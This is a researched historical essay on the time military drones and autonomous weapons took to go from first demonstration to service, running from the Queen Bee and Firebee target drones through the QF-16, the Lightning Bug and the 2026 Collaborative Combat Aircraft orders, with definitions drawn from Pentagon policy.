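# From Demonstration to Deployment: How Long Military Autonomy Has Taken to Enter Service

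## What counts as demonstrating military autonomy, and what counts as fielding it?

A drone is a vehicle with nobody aboard, however people control it. Armed forces use drones to scout, strike and carry supplies, and as targets for gunners and pilots. *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015* (Grant, 2020), a dissertation on why the US services adopted some drones and rejected others, dates the start of American work on drones to 1915. Most drones are remotely piloted, meaning a person at a distance makes the decisions moment to moment. Some have a degree of autonomy, the ability of a machine to choose its own actions toward a goal, within limits people have set, without constant human control.

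Many of these machines worked in tests long before an ordinary unit received them, and many never reached one. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered production of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones that will fly with crewed fighters and carry out tasks the fighter pilots assign. Whether a machine enters service soon after a successful first demonstration depends heavily on what counts as a demonstration, what counts as service, and whose test is taken as the starting point.

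### Empty cockpits, autopilots and machine decisions

A vehicle with nobody aboard may still need several people to operate it, and it may make no decisions itself. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that a single small strike drone in Ukraine can occupy three to six people, among them a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

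In automatic flight, by contrast, equipment holds a course and height, follows a stored route, or takes off and lands by rules that engineers wrote beforehand. Airliners fly this way every day.

Software begins to make decisions when it has a goal and chooses among ways of reaching it, for instance by deciding which of several objects to examine first or how to get around a radar. Such software can also run on crewed vehicles. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, has a separate provision for weapons that defend crewed platforms and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks, and that can select and engage incoming objects while an operator supervises.

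The QF-16, a retired F-16 fighter that Boeing converted into a target drone, has some automatic flight but makes no decisions about its mission. On its first flight without a pilot aboard, in September 2013, it took off and landed automatically while two Air Force test pilots flew it from a ground station, according to Boeing (2013). A ground crew steered the Predator, a long-endurance American drone, and decided when to fire. The CCA will be more autonomous because it will carry mission autonomy, software that decides how a drone carries out its task, as distinct from software that only keeps it flying.

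The Pentagon classifies autonomy in weapons mainly by whether an operator chooses the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. The U.S. Air Force uses "semi-autonomous" more loosely in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, its June 2026 announcement of the production order, to describe both flight and the finished aircraft.

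When autonomy is defined by the operator's role, the same hardware can count as autonomous in one use and not in another. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The Altius can recognise and track targets by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A unit can therefore own a machine with an ability that the unit's rules forbid it to use. The definitions may also change, because in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

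### From prototype to force

A prototype is usually the earliest physical stage. When General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A, one of the two CCA prototypes, in August 2025 (date from Janes), the flight showed that the company could build the aircraft and that it would fly, but not whether it could do a wingman's work. Funding a prototype also does not guarantee a usable product. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is a fast route for prototyping and fielding within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by Congress's auditors, found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Some of the efforts it reviewed ended without producing anything a unit could use.

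A demonstration is the first documented test in which a system performs the military function in question, outside simulation. Test teams generally choose the place, the weather and the target, and have their own engineers there to fix what breaks. The test shows that the function is possible, but not how often the system will fail, how well it will work when an enemy jams its radio link, whether ordinary crews can operate it, or what it will cost to keep in service. In an older overview of defence buying, the Congressional Research Service attributed up to 70 per cent of a system's lifetime cost to the years after it enters service.

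Historians sometimes use "demonstrate" in a more demanding sense. In *Air Force UAVs*, a history of the service's drones up to 2000, Ehrhard (2010) concluded that they "failed to demonstrate operational utility". By then the Air Force had tested many types and flown one of them on thousands of missions over Southeast Asia, so Ehrhard must have meant that the drones had not proved useful to commanders who could also call on satellites, crewed aircraft and long-range missiles, not that they did not work. Grant starts from a similar puzzle in a later period, when the services had mature technology, money and an operational need but still did not adopt the most capable drones.

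A programme of record is an acquisition effort with its own approved requirement and its own line in the multi-year budget. In the traditional process, a programme usually gets this status at Milestone B, the review that opens full engineering development, where officials also approve a baseline for cost, schedule and performance. The budget line puts the programme in the Pentagon's five-year projection of its funding and manpower (Congressional Research Service, 2025). This status shows an outsider that the institution wants the system and has set money aside for it, but little new about the machine itself. The service can still cancel the programme.

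The production decision comes at Milestone C. Production begins at a low rate, partly to settle the manufacturing process and partly to supply units for operational testing, which shows how the system performs in realistic use. Full-rate production is approved only after that testing. The CCA contracts of June 2026 compressed this sequence by covering engineering development and production together. Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reported that the two aircraft will drop the "Y" that marks a prototype. The U.S. Air Force decided to produce them before choosing a primary supplier for the mission autonomy software that will let them act as wingmen, which it plans to do by summer 2027.

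The Department of Defense defines fielding as placing a weapon into "operational use (rather than testing, exercises, or experiments)", or making it available for such use. The definition covers prototypes as well as full programmes, so a system can go to war as a prototype, skipping the stages between demonstration and full production. It could also cover a drone that is available for use but still in a warehouse. A stricter definition is more useful for measuring delay: delivery to an ordinary operational unit that uses the system for its intended purpose.

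Initial operational capability (IOC) is the date a service declares that a first unit can use the system as intended. Under the general standard in DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, an online guide from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, some of the units due to receive a system must have it and be able to use and maintain it. Each programme sets its own specifics in its requirements document, so two programmes' IOC dates may be based on different criteria.

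Use at scale is the last stage and the least clearly defined. Full operational capability, the formal term, means that every unit due to receive the system has it and can maintain it, so a service that planned to equip only one squadron reaches it with one squadron. The Air Force hopes to buy more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000. Even heavy use may not last. Bad weather in December 1972 made the Air Force depend almost entirely on drones to photograph bomb damage in Vietnam, but by Ehrhard's account drones had still not become established in the service after 30 years of investment.

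### Two clocks

Concept lag is the time from the first demonstration of a function by any system to its first fielding by any system. Programme lag is the time from a single programme's first demonstration to its fielding.

The time an armed drone took to go from demonstration to fielding depends on which test counts as the demonstration. An American jet drone fired a guided missile in tests in the early 1970s. The Predator fired its first Hellfire, a laser-guided missile, in early 2001 and was striking targets in Afghanistan that autumn. The lag is about thirty years if measured from the 1970s tests, but less than a year if measured from the Predator's first Hellfire shot.

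Simple arithmetic connects the two figures. For whichever system reaches a unit first:

concept lag = programme lag + (date of that system's first demonstration − date of anyone's first demonstration)

The bracket can be zero but never negative, so the concept lag is always at least as long as the programme lag of the first system fielded. For the armed drone, almost all of the thirty years falls within the bracket, between one team's test and another team's test a generation later. The speed with which the Air Force armed the Predator cannot explain that gap. The short programme lag also needs a qualification, since the Predator had been flying reconnaissance over the Balkans since the mid-1990s. The aircraft and crews were already in place when the Air Force tested adding a missile in 2001.

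### The counting rules

- Both clocks start with the first documented test, outside simulation, in which a system performs the function. A first flight starts them only where flying is most of the job, as it is for a target drone. The CCA's first flight does not count; a prototype carrying out a task that a fighter pilot assigned would.
- Both clocks stop when an ordinary operational unit receives the system and uses it for its intended purpose. Test squadrons and units that exist to experiment do not stop them. Where the record has no delivery date, the declared IOC stands in for it. Operational use in war also stops the clocks, whether or not anyone has declared IOC, which is why the Predator's strikes in autumn 2001 count. Waiting for a formal declaration would lengthen its programme lag.
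- The concept clock takes in every country, so one force can start it and another can stop it.
- A function that depends on autonomy counts as fielded only if the unit has permission to use it. Dormant software does not count.
- A cancelled programme has no programme lag. It goes down as never fielded, with the time from demonstration to cancellation beside it, and the concept clock runs on until some other system reaches a unit.
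- An unfinished programme gets a minimum, the time from its demonstration to December 2026, with the words "at least" in front.
- If a force fields a system and later gives it up, both clocks stay stopped. A later programme that revives the function starts a programme clock of its own.

The rules for counting cancelled and unfinished programmes matter most. Suppose four programmes demonstrate the same function, one reaches a squadron after three years, and the service cancels the others. The average lag of the finished programmes is three years, even though three of the four never entered service. Unfinished programmes also make the average look too short, because the slowest ones are not yet in it. GAO's auditors had a similar problem in 2026. They put the average time for a major programme to deliver a capability at over 12 years and expected the figure to rise, since several programmes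 had delayed interim steps or had yet to set new delivery dates.

### What the choice of clock does to the answer

Adoption of the armed drone after a first demonstration was clearly rapid when measured by the programme clock but clearly not when measured by the concept clock, even though both measurements use the same events.

Each way of measuring the time to fielding has its own bias. Counting from the start of a programme can make one that began after decades of other people's failures look fast simply because it had better radios, engines and navigation available. This measure also gives no figure for cancelled programmes.

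The concept clock has the opposite fault, because it counts years when some necessary part did not exist. Ehrhard found that the lack of a cheap and reliable way for a drone to fix its position held back adoption during the early decades, so a long concept lag does not by itself show that officers resisted a good idea. The lag also depends on how the function is described. The clock starts in the early 1970s if the function is "a drone fires a guided missile", but no later than the Second World War if it is "an aircraft with nobody aboard attacks a target", since the US Army Air Forces loaded worn-out bombers with explosives and flew them on automatic pilot during that war.

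This choice matters even more for autonomy. The Israeli Harpy could detect and attack radars by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. By that test, autonomy had entered service by then. CSIS sets a much stricter test, requiring a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find the target and choose how to strike it. Its analysts wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded such a system, though they thought Russia had come closest. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different functions, but mixing them could make autonomy look either long established or perpetually late.

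Which lag to use also depends on who is asking. Someone who watched the missile tests of the early 1970s and wanted to know when armed drones would reach a squadron needed the concept lag, while an officer who watched the Predator's first Hellfire shot needed the programme lag. Neither could have been sure which lag applied at the time, because a successful test does not show whether that particular programme will reach a unit.

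## Why did target drones reach service quickly, from the 1930s to the QF-16?

Target drones give gunners, pilots and missile crews something realistic to shoot at. Some are purpose-built, and others are retired fighters that contractors have converted. They have gone from a first successful flight to regular use more dependably than any other kind of drone, often within three years and in one case within about a year. The exceptions, which include a British target that failed its trials and an American stealth target that still does not exist, help to explain the successes.

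### From the Queen Bee to the Firebee

In the early 1930s the Royal Aircraft Establishment, Britain's aviation research centre, fitted three Fairey IIIF floatplanes with radio control so the Royal Navy could fire at them. According to Guinness World Records' *First remote-controlled (RC) aircraft*, the first crashed within seconds of its launch from HMS Valiant in January 1932, because the acceleration toppled the autopilot's gyroscopes. The second crashed in April when its rudder controls failed. The third flew successfully that September and landed in rough seas. In January 1933 ships of the Home Fleet fired at this aircraft, the Fairey Queen, for two hours without hitting it.

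The gunners evidently needed practice, but each Fairey Queen was worth more than £5,000. *Wonders of World Aviation*, a British magazine of the 1930s, gave that price as the reason for developing a cheaper target. *Queen Bee* (Haynes, 2002) traces the new aircraft to a 1933 Air Ministry specification, which responded to the poor anti-aircraft shooting of both the Navy and the Army. De Havilland's design, the Queen Bee, combined parts of its Tiger Moth biplane with a wooden fuselage. According to the de Havilland Aircraft Museum's *de Havilland DH82B Queen Bee*, wood was cheaper than the Tiger Moth's metal frame and would float if the aircraft came down in the sea.

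The Queen Bee flew with a pilot aboard on 5 January 1935 and made a complete flight without one later that year. By July, according to *QUEEN BEE RADIO PLANE*, a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, ships and shore batteries were regularly practising on it and the Royal Air Force had formed a special flight to operate it. If the report was right, the programme lag was under six months. Haynes gives a firmer date for use with the fleet, February 1936, which makes the lag about a year at most. Measured from the Fairey Queen's successful flight in September 1932, the concept lag was about three years, or nearly three and a half using Haynes's date. These figures exclude the ten years of work on radio control that the newspaper credited for the aircraft's secret equipment.

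The Queen Bee was useful despite being unreliable. Haynes quotes the diary of a midshipman on the cruiser HMAS Australia, which launched Queen Bees for the Mediterranean Fleet in February and March 1936. Of the ten flights in the diary, six ended with the aircraft shot down or crashed. Two of the crashes were due to loss of control, and on another flight the drone flew away and landed safely 56 miles off. The commander-in-chief still praised the ship's efficiency. Losing a target cost money, but nobody died and the gunners had already had some of their practice.

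Haynes counts 420 Queen Bees built by July 1944 and the museum 412, while NOVA's *DH.82B Queen Bee (UK)* gives 380 as the number that served and 1947 as the year they were retired. Britain needed targets, but not every design succeeded. The Air Ministry ordered 65 of another target, the Airspeed Queen Wasp, on condition that it passed its tests. It performed badly, and the company completed only seven, according to *Airspeed Queen Wasp* on the enthusiast site Coletti's Combat Aircraft.

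The first American target drone built in large numbers grew out of the radio-controlled models of Reginald Denny, an English actor with a model-aircraft shop in Hollywood. The Army Air Corps ordered 50 aircraft after a demonstration of his RP-4, which dates from November 1939. (The March Field Air Museum's *OQ-2 / RP-5 Radioplane* gives 53, and dates the order to 1940.) Clark (2000), *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a study of why the Air Force had struggled to adopt combat drones, has Denny's company starting to supply the Army in 1941, which suggests a lag of one to two years. Mass production came in 1943 and 1944. The production figures in *Radioplane OQ-14/TDD*, a reference history of the type, add up to about 18,500 aircraft across the three main wartime models. Gunners destroyed thousands of them, so the services had to keep ordering more. Demand continued after the war, and the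 Pima Air & Space Museum reports that by the mid-1980s manufacturers had built more than 70,000 of a later Radioplane family, for 18 countries.

Small propeller drones were little use for training jet pilots, who also practised on sleeves and banners towed at about half the speed of their own aircraft. In 1948 the U.S. Air Force asked for a jet target, and Ryan Aeronautical won the competition with the Firebee. It first flew under power in 1951, and the Air Force ordered it into production that year, according to *Teledyne Ryan Q-2/KDA/xQM-34/BGM-34 Firebee*. Clark puts the first order at 32 drones.

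The Firebee took longer to reach an ordinary unit than its early production order suggests. Basham (1974), in *RPV's Make the Difference*, writes that the Air Force formed a drone squadron at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in July 1957, but shortages of equipment and trained people delayed its first launch until July 1958, seven years after the Firebee's first powered flight. Seven years is an upper limit for the programme lag, because the Army and Navy had their own versions and other units may have used the Firebee earlier. Still, the delay at Tyndall shows that an early production order did not guarantee enough trained people to operate the drone.

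Use grew fast once the squadron was working. The squadron made its 1,000th launch in May 1962, and by 1974 every pilot in the Aerospace Defense Command, which guarded American airspace, had to fire weapons at Tyndall at least once a year. Pilots did not need to hit the drone. Shinabery's *Early Firebees tested at Holloman* quotes a museum registrar who had worked on the tests as saying that the testers "actually wanted a near miss", since the drones were expensive. Electronic scoring later let ground crews judge a missile by how close it passed, and one Firebee survived 87 flights. Ryan built more than 6,500 Firebee targets for the American services and also adapted the design for reconnaissance and attack.

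### The QF-4 and the QF-16

A Firebee is much smaller than a fighter, so for some tests the Air Force converts retired fighters into what it calls full-scale aerial targets. The QF-4, a converted F-4 Phantom, replaced an earlier conversion, the QF-106, in 1997. FlightGlobal reported that BAE Systems delivered 314 QF-4s over 16 years, and that missiles had brought down 250 of them by the last delivery. By then, the QF-4s had flown more than 16,000 sorties with a pilot aboard and just over 600 without one.

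By the mid-2000s the Air Force needed to replace its F-4 target drones because the F-4 no longer resembled the fighters American pilots expected to meet, it was becoming hard to maintain, and suitable airframes were running out. In 2010 it contracted Boeing to convert 126 retired F-16s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first QF-16 flew with a pilot in May 2012.

The QF-16 first flew with an empty cockpit at Tyndall on 19 September 2013. A pilot made the usual checks, climbed out and locked the canopy from outside (Valencia, 2013, *First unmanned QF-16 flight takes place*). A controller on the opposite side of the base then took over. The aircraft took off automatically, flew a series of simulated manoeuvres, went supersonic and landed automatically about an hour after take-off. The programme passed Milestone C, the production decision, the next month.

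Testing then moved to Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico for live missile shots. DOT&E's *QF-16 FSAT*, the Pentagon operational test office's assessment for fiscal 2014, reports that the Air Force had flown 99 test sorties by September 2014. Only four of them were dedicated operational tests, and only two of those four had an empty cockpit. The equipment that turns an F-16 into a drone failed 25 times in 776.6 hours, or once every 31.1 hours, against a requirement of 45 hours. An Army reliability model predicted practically no improvement, with 31.2 hours between failures by the time the whole fleet was in place.

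The testers nevertheless saw progress towards a suitable target. The Air Force planned to prepare a backup aircraft for every scheduled sortie, and aimed to launch for 95 per cent of scheduled events. With a spare ready, a squadron can tolerate a drone that breaks down more often than its specification allows. The same failure rate would be much harder to accept on a combat mission, where the aircraft might break down far from base.

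The Air Force planned to reach IOC between October and December 2015, according to the fiscal 2014 assessment. Boeing delivered the first production aircraft in February 2015, as scheduled. Late that June its inspectors found badly made wire splices, terminations and routing on a QF-16 at its Florida plant, then similar faults on the first three production aircraft, which were already at Tyndall. The repairs took time, and the programme did not have clearance for full QF-16 services until fiscal 2016, according to the fiscal 2016 edition of DOT&E's *QF-16 FSAT*. The testers did not say that the wiring caused the delay to IOC, though it is the most likely explanation.

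Air Combat Command declared initial operational capability for the QF-16 on 23 September 2016, with 15 aircraft (Farr 2016, *QF-16 reaches operational capability milestone*). That was roughly nine months to a year late, and the Air Force still had not funded or done the cybersecurity testing that the test office had recommended.

The QF-16 reached initial operational capability (IOC) three years and four days after its first flight with an empty cockpit, in 2013. The lag is somewhat shorter, between 17 months and three years, if it ends when an ordinary unit first uses the aircraft. The 82nd Aerial Targets Squadron, whose job is to fly targets for others to fire at, received its first production aircraft 17 months after the 2013 flight. *Unmanned F-16s declared IOC*, published by C4ISRNET, reports the squadron commander's statement that his unit flew pilotless missions for F-35 tests before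 IOC.

Boeing delivered the 127th and last QF-16 conversion in late 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Marks Final Delivery of Converted QF-16 Target Drone to USAF* (2025). That is about 12 aircraft a year since early 2015. The test office had urged the Air Force to fund at least 25 a year, so the program got less money than its users wanted, even though the drone had a secure place in the force.

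### The customers were already waiting

American law created part of the demand. Farr explains that under Title 10, Section 2366 of the U.S. Code, a missile must undergo lethality testing before full-scale production, and that the 82nd is the only Defense Department unit that can provide full-scale targets for it. Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine programmes all use the unit. Retiring the QF-4 without a successor would probably have delayed missiles unrelated to drones. A few days after IOC, the squadron was preparing back-to-back missions for AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, with Navy and Air Force fighters.

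The law dates only from the 1980s, so it cannot explain the Queen Bee, the Radioplane models or the Firebee. Demand for those came from training. The Royal Navy had watched its gunners miss for two hours, the US Army was about to train huge numbers of anti-aircraft crews, and the Air Force had jet pilots practising on slow banners. Each time, the customer knew what the machine was for before anyone demonstrated it, and often wrote the requirement first.

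Each new target also replaced something already in use, which saved a good deal of preparation. When the QF-16 arrived, the 82nd already had controllers, maintenance crews and two test ranges. The Air Force also had a budget line for developing targets and their control systems, which its 2015 request placed in the category for upgrading equipment in service. Nobody had to write new doctrine or find a new mission. Crewed aircraft did not compete for the work, since no one would put a pilot in the path of a live missile.

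These advantages do not guarantee a suitable target when one is needed. The test office warned in both 2014 and 2016 that the QF-16 could not adequately stand in for fifth-generation fighters, the newest type, which are hard to see on radar. An Air Force analysis had recommended further study of future targets in March 2007, and a fifth-generation target had supporters in Congress, the Pentagon leadership, the Air Force and the Navy. Militarnyi's *Boeing Completes Contract to Convert F-16 Fighters to QF-16 Target Drones* reports that one candidate, the 5GAT, crashed during flight tests in 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *QF-16 Full-Scale Aerial Target* reports that the Air Force is now asking companies for proposals to keep up to 90 QF-16s flying until at least 2035 because it has no suitable replacement.

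The stealth target has the same law, squadron and customers behind it as the QF-16, so demand alone cannot explain why the QF-16 took only three years. The QF-16 was also technically easier. Hundreds of retired F-16s, a proven supersonic aircraft, were in storage, and Boeing needed about six months to convert each one. The Air Force has no such stock of surplus stealth fighters, so a realistic stealth target probably needs a new airframe.

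### Was a pilotless F-16 nearly a combat drone?

An F-16 that took off, broke the sound barrier and landed with nobody aboard could easily have looked, in 2013, like a combat drone that needed only a few additions. The airframe gives some support to this idea. The test office noted that the QF-16 keeps the F-16's flight performance and payload capacity, and it can carry jamming pods, chaff and flares. But most of what makes a fighter useful in combat was missing:

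- It had no radar with which to find an enemy. Technicians usually remove the radar when an F-16 goes into long-term storage, and Boeing fits ballast to make up the weight.
- It had no gun. A smoke generator fills the space, so that pilots can see the target from far away or mark a simulated kill.
- Its control link worked only within line of sight in 2013. This was enough for a test range, and Boeing said it was working on the limitation.
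- It had no mission autonomy, so no software on board could choose what to attack or how to respond to a threat.
- It had no combat crews or tactics. The squadron trained people to present a target, and its measure of success was whether the aircraft was there when a test needed it.

Boeing equipped the QF-16 to serve as a target. Antennas on its wings, nose and tail track incoming missiles and estimate whether they would have destroyed the aircraft. Explosive charges near the centre of the fuselage destroy it if controllers lose command. These additions suit an empty range, but a combat drone would need very different equipment and a control link that an enemy could not easily jam.

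The Air Force fired a missile from a pilotless fighter more than five years before the QF-16 flew without a pilot on board. On 9 January 2008, a detachment of the 82nd launched an air-to-ground missile from a QF-4 that a crew was flying from a ground station at Holloman. The missile was a new Navy weapon for attacking air-defence radars. *Historical drone missile launched* (Kocin, 2008) reports an officer's remark that it was the first time the drone had been able to "shoot back". UPI (2008) presented the launch as a milestone in arming drones.

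The "first" applied only to air-to-ground missiles fired from full-scale target drones; the Predator had been firing Hellfires in combat since 2001. The detachment's commander described the benefit as a new way to test forward-firing weapons without risking crews or valuable aircraft. By that account, the missile was under test and the QF-4 was a cheap, safe launcher. A controller on a familiar range had fired at a target that the test team had arranged. This showed that a converted fighter can release a missile by remote control, but gave little evidence of whether it could find and attack a defended radar in war.

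There is no public evidence that a programme to arm the QF-4 followed. The aircraft flew as a target until its last pilotless mission in August 2016, and its replacement, the QF-16, arrived without a radar or a gun. The Air Force had good reason not to arm the QF-4, since it was retiring the F-4 as too old even to simulate enemy aircraft.

By 2016 the idea of using a pilotless F-16 in combat had returned. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, was publicly describing one that would fly alongside an F-35, and the Air Force had a Loyal Wingman programme to develop the idea, which later led to F-16s flown by software. The 82nd had more experience than anyone of operating F-16s with empty cockpits, but its commander told C4ISRNET that the squadron had taken part in none of the programme's technology demonstrations. It had only answered questions, mostly about the target control system, and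 passed on lessons about maintaining and operating large drones.

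## Why were early combat drones tested, sometimes used, and then dropped?

Combat drones are older than target drones but have a much worse record of staying in service. Between 1918 and 1979 the American services built a flying bomb, an assault drone, an anti-submarine helicopter, a reconnaissance jet and a missile-firing version of that jet. Three of the five were used in war, but by 1980 none had a combat role.

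### The Kettering Bug and the TDR-1

The US Army ordered 25 Kettering Bugs in January 1918. The Bug was a small pilotless biplane, designed under Charles Kettering of General Motors to carry 180 pounds of explosives about 40 miles. After launch, preset controls held its course to a chosen point, where it would shed its wings and fall.

By Clark's count, only eight of the Bug's 36 test flights succeeded, and the catapult, engine and gyroscopes all needed more work. Engineers had built the Bug to fly once, so testing used up the aircraft, and a crash usually left little evidence of its cause. The project cost $275,000 and gave the Army nothing it could use in the war. A similar Navy project, Elmer Sperry's Flying Bomb, had only sporadic success before the Navy cancelled it in 1922. Clark thinks a joint effort might have done better. Perhaps it would have, but neither team knew how to keep an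 aircraft reliably stable and on course without a pilot. A flying bomb's function is to hit a target, and Clark records no hits by the Bug, so strictly speaking it was never demonstrated. Its poor performance is enough to explain why the Army dropped it.

Radio control solved part of the problem by letting an operator in another aircraft correct a drone's course. In April 1941 the US Navy flew a remotely piloted torpedo bomber, the TG-2, from a mother aircraft 20 miles away. The drone released a dummy torpedo that hit a raft towed by a manoeuvring destroyer. The Navy then ordered 500 assault drones and 170 mother aircraft.

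The TDR-1, the assault drone the Navy sent to the Pacific, dived into its target with a 2,000-pound bomb while an operator watched through a television camera in its nose. In July 1944 Special Task Group One launched four at the Japanese merchant ship *Yamazuki Maru*, and two hit. Clark calls this the first operational mission, although the ship was already wrecked and aground on Guadalcanal. In September and October the unit launched 46 TDR-1s from Banika Island, and about half hit their targets. Combat use came about three and a half years after the torpedo test.

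The Navy then dropped the drone, more likely because it no longer needed the weapon than because of its accuracy, which was respectable for 1944. Crewed carrier aircraft were already sinking Japanese ships in large numbers, and the Solomon Islands were no longer a major front. The Army's Aphrodite project, which filled worn-out bombers with explosives, also hurt the reputation of drones. A pilot and a technician took off in each bomber and parachuted out over England, and a control aircraft then steered it to Germany. Every bomber crashed, missed or was shot down, and General Carl Spaatz ended the project in January 1945. Germany, meanwhile, had been launching thousands of V-1 flying bombs, which flew without an operator.

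### The QH-50

The US Navy returned to armed drones in the late 1950s because its smaller destroyers could detect submarines beyond the range of the ships' own weapons and had no room for a crewed helicopter. The QH-50, a small pilotless helicopter made by Gyrodyne, could take off from these destroyers. An operator on the ship guided it to the submarine's position, where it dropped a homing torpedo.

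Pilotless test flights of the QH-50 began in 1960 and destroyers were using it by about 1963, a programme lag of roughly three years. The Navy bought more than 700 and lost about half of them, mostly in accidents. The drone had little backup equipment, so if one radio or control part failed over open water, the Navy usually lost the aircraft. Some destroyers off Vietnam fitted theirs with television cameras to find targets for naval guns. The Navy withdrew the QH-50 from anti-submarine work around 1970, as it turned to crewed helicopters small enough for its escort ships.

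*Automating Violence* (McKinnon, 2022), a dissertation on American drone warfare up to 1970, reproduces company pamphlets that offered the QH-50 with various weapons and for several kinds of battlefield support. McKinnon argues that drones rose less because they were useful than because of worries that pilots might die, break under interrogation or turn against a war. The QH-50's accident record is consistent with McKinnon's doubts about their usefulness. The Navy had a more practical reason for buying it, since small destroyers needed to reach distant submarines and had no pilots to replace.

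### The Lightning Bug

The Lightning Bug came closer than any other early combat drone to becoming a permanent part of the force. It began as a response to the loss of a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in May 1960 and the trial of its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Air Force leaders approved a $70 million contract for a reconnaissance drone called Red Wagon, but Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, blocked the money to protect a crewed spy plane already in development.

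Secret intelligence money overcame the obstacle. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), set up in 1961 to run spy satellites and aircraft and kept secret until 1992, paid for the drone through Big Safari, an Air Force office that modified aircraft quickly and with little paperwork. In February 1962, by Ehrhard's account, Ryan Aeronautical received just over $1 million to turn four Firebee targets into camera carriers. The Air Force declared the system, then called Fire Fly, operational 91 days after Ryan received the contract. The Air Force itself paid for little beyond the salaries of the people who flew and supported it.

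A contractor could convert a target drone in 91 days, but it took much longer for a unit to use one. In the spring of 1962 the Fire Fly flew from New Mexico to Utah and back, and fighters failed to shoot it down in a test with live weapons. Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, then refused it, but Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, accepted it. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, a launch aircraft was taxiing out with the drones when General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, stopped the mission to keep them secret from the Soviet Union. The drone made its first operational flight, over China, on 20 August 1964, a programme lag of a little over two years from the 1962 tests.

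The first results were dismal. Seven missions brought back two reels of film and several drones were lost, so SAC sent its senior maintenance officer, a major general, to fix the operation or close it. New drones and closer supervision kept it going. The political advantage of using drones was clear by November 1964, when China shot one down. The story made the front page of the *New York Times* but caused little controversy, whereas the downing of Powers's U-2 had wrecked a summit.

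SAC soon used the drones for work that no crew could do. On 13 February 1966 a specially equipped Lightning Bug flew towards a Soviet-made SA-2 missile over North Vietnam and transmitted its guidance and fuze signals until the missile exploded. American engineers used the recording to build better jammers. Another drone, testing a new Navy jamming pod, drew more than ten missiles before one brought it down.

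The SA-2 also forced a change in the ordinary missions. In late 1965 the defences shot down 16 of 24 high-altitude drones. Ryan responded with a version that flew below the clouds, which went from idea to combat flight in just over six months, by the spring of 1966. The low-altitude models eventually flew 2,369 missions, almost 70 per cent of the wartime total. Ehrhard puts that total at more than 3,500 sorties, while Clark counts 3,435 sorties by 1,016 drones in Southeast Asia between 1964 and 1975. About 200 drones were lost in combat, and an airframe lasted about three and a half missions on average.

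Some of the other losses happened during recovery. Lightning Bugs came down by parachute, and in early attempts to catch them in mid-air by helicopter, 40 per cent of the drones were lost along with their film. By 1972 the helicopters were catching more than 98 per cent.

That improvement came in time for Linebacker II, the bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972. Monsoon cloud hid the targets from aircraft photographing from higher up. At the peak of the campaign, SAC flew 77 drone sorties, against 12 by crewed RF-4C reconnaissance jets, and the drones covered 93 per cent of the targets planners wanted photographed for bomb damage. According to Air Force Magazine (1973), low-flying drones took most of the pictures that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used to brief Congress on the bombing.

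Drones flew only about 12 per cent of American reconnaissance sorties in 1972, and an average of 3 per cent over the whole Vietnam War. General Robert Marsh, who had directed the Air Force's drone purchases, later called them "more of a novelty" than a real capability. Ehrhard counters that the Air Force would not have sent crews over Hanoi at all in the conditions the drones flew in. The drones were therefore more valuable than their share of sorties suggests, but they also saved fewer pilots than people often assume.

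Early combat drones were expensive to use. In 1969 the low-altitude drones cost $100 million to buy and $250 million to operate. Each mission directly involved almost 30 people and required a launch aircraft, a recovery helicopter and a courier jet for the film. Electronic warfare aircraft flew 75 sorties a month in support. Yet the drones photographed fewer than half of their planned targets before the 1973 ceasefire, mainly because they flew off course.

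The drone force disappeared quickly once it lost its sponsors and missions. President Nixon stopped flights over China in July 1971, before a planned visit there. A high-altitude version intercepted radar and radio signals off Korea until 1975, when satellites took over. The NRO, by then mainly a satellite organisation, handed its drones and spy planes to the Air Force in 1974, and the drone flights over Vietnam ended with the fall of Saigon the next year. In July 1976 SAC passed its drones to Tactical Air Command, which had been asking for them for a decade. The Air Force disbanded the drone group less than three years later, and Clark reports that more than 60 drones went into storage.

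### Missiles from a Firebee

While the Lightning Bug was still flying over Vietnam, the Air Force tried to arm it. Ryan had first proposed arming the Firebee in 1953 and dropped 250-pound bombs from one in 1964, according to AIN's *Armed UAVs have track record* (2006). The push for guided missiles came from the Middle East, where Egypt was placing Soviet-made missile and gun batteries along the Suez Canal in August 1970. The United States did not want to attack them with crewed jets. In March 1971 the Air Force hired Ryan to build a drone that could attack such sites, and Ryan built the BGM-34A in less than a year from parts of six earlier drones.

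On 14 December 1971 a BGM-34A fired a Maverick, a television-guided missile, at an old radar van in the desert. Clark quotes the engineer who led the test on how the operator aimed it:

1. The drone carried a television camera with a zoom lens in its nose, and sent the picture to an operator in a control van on the ground. The operator saw the target from about five miles away.
2. At three miles the operator switched to the picture from the missile's own camera.
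3. At about two and a half miles the missile locked on to the image of the van.
4. The operator fired, and the missile hit the centre of the van about nine seconds later.

The drone was therefore remotely piloted throughout, and only the missile guided itself, after it had locked on.

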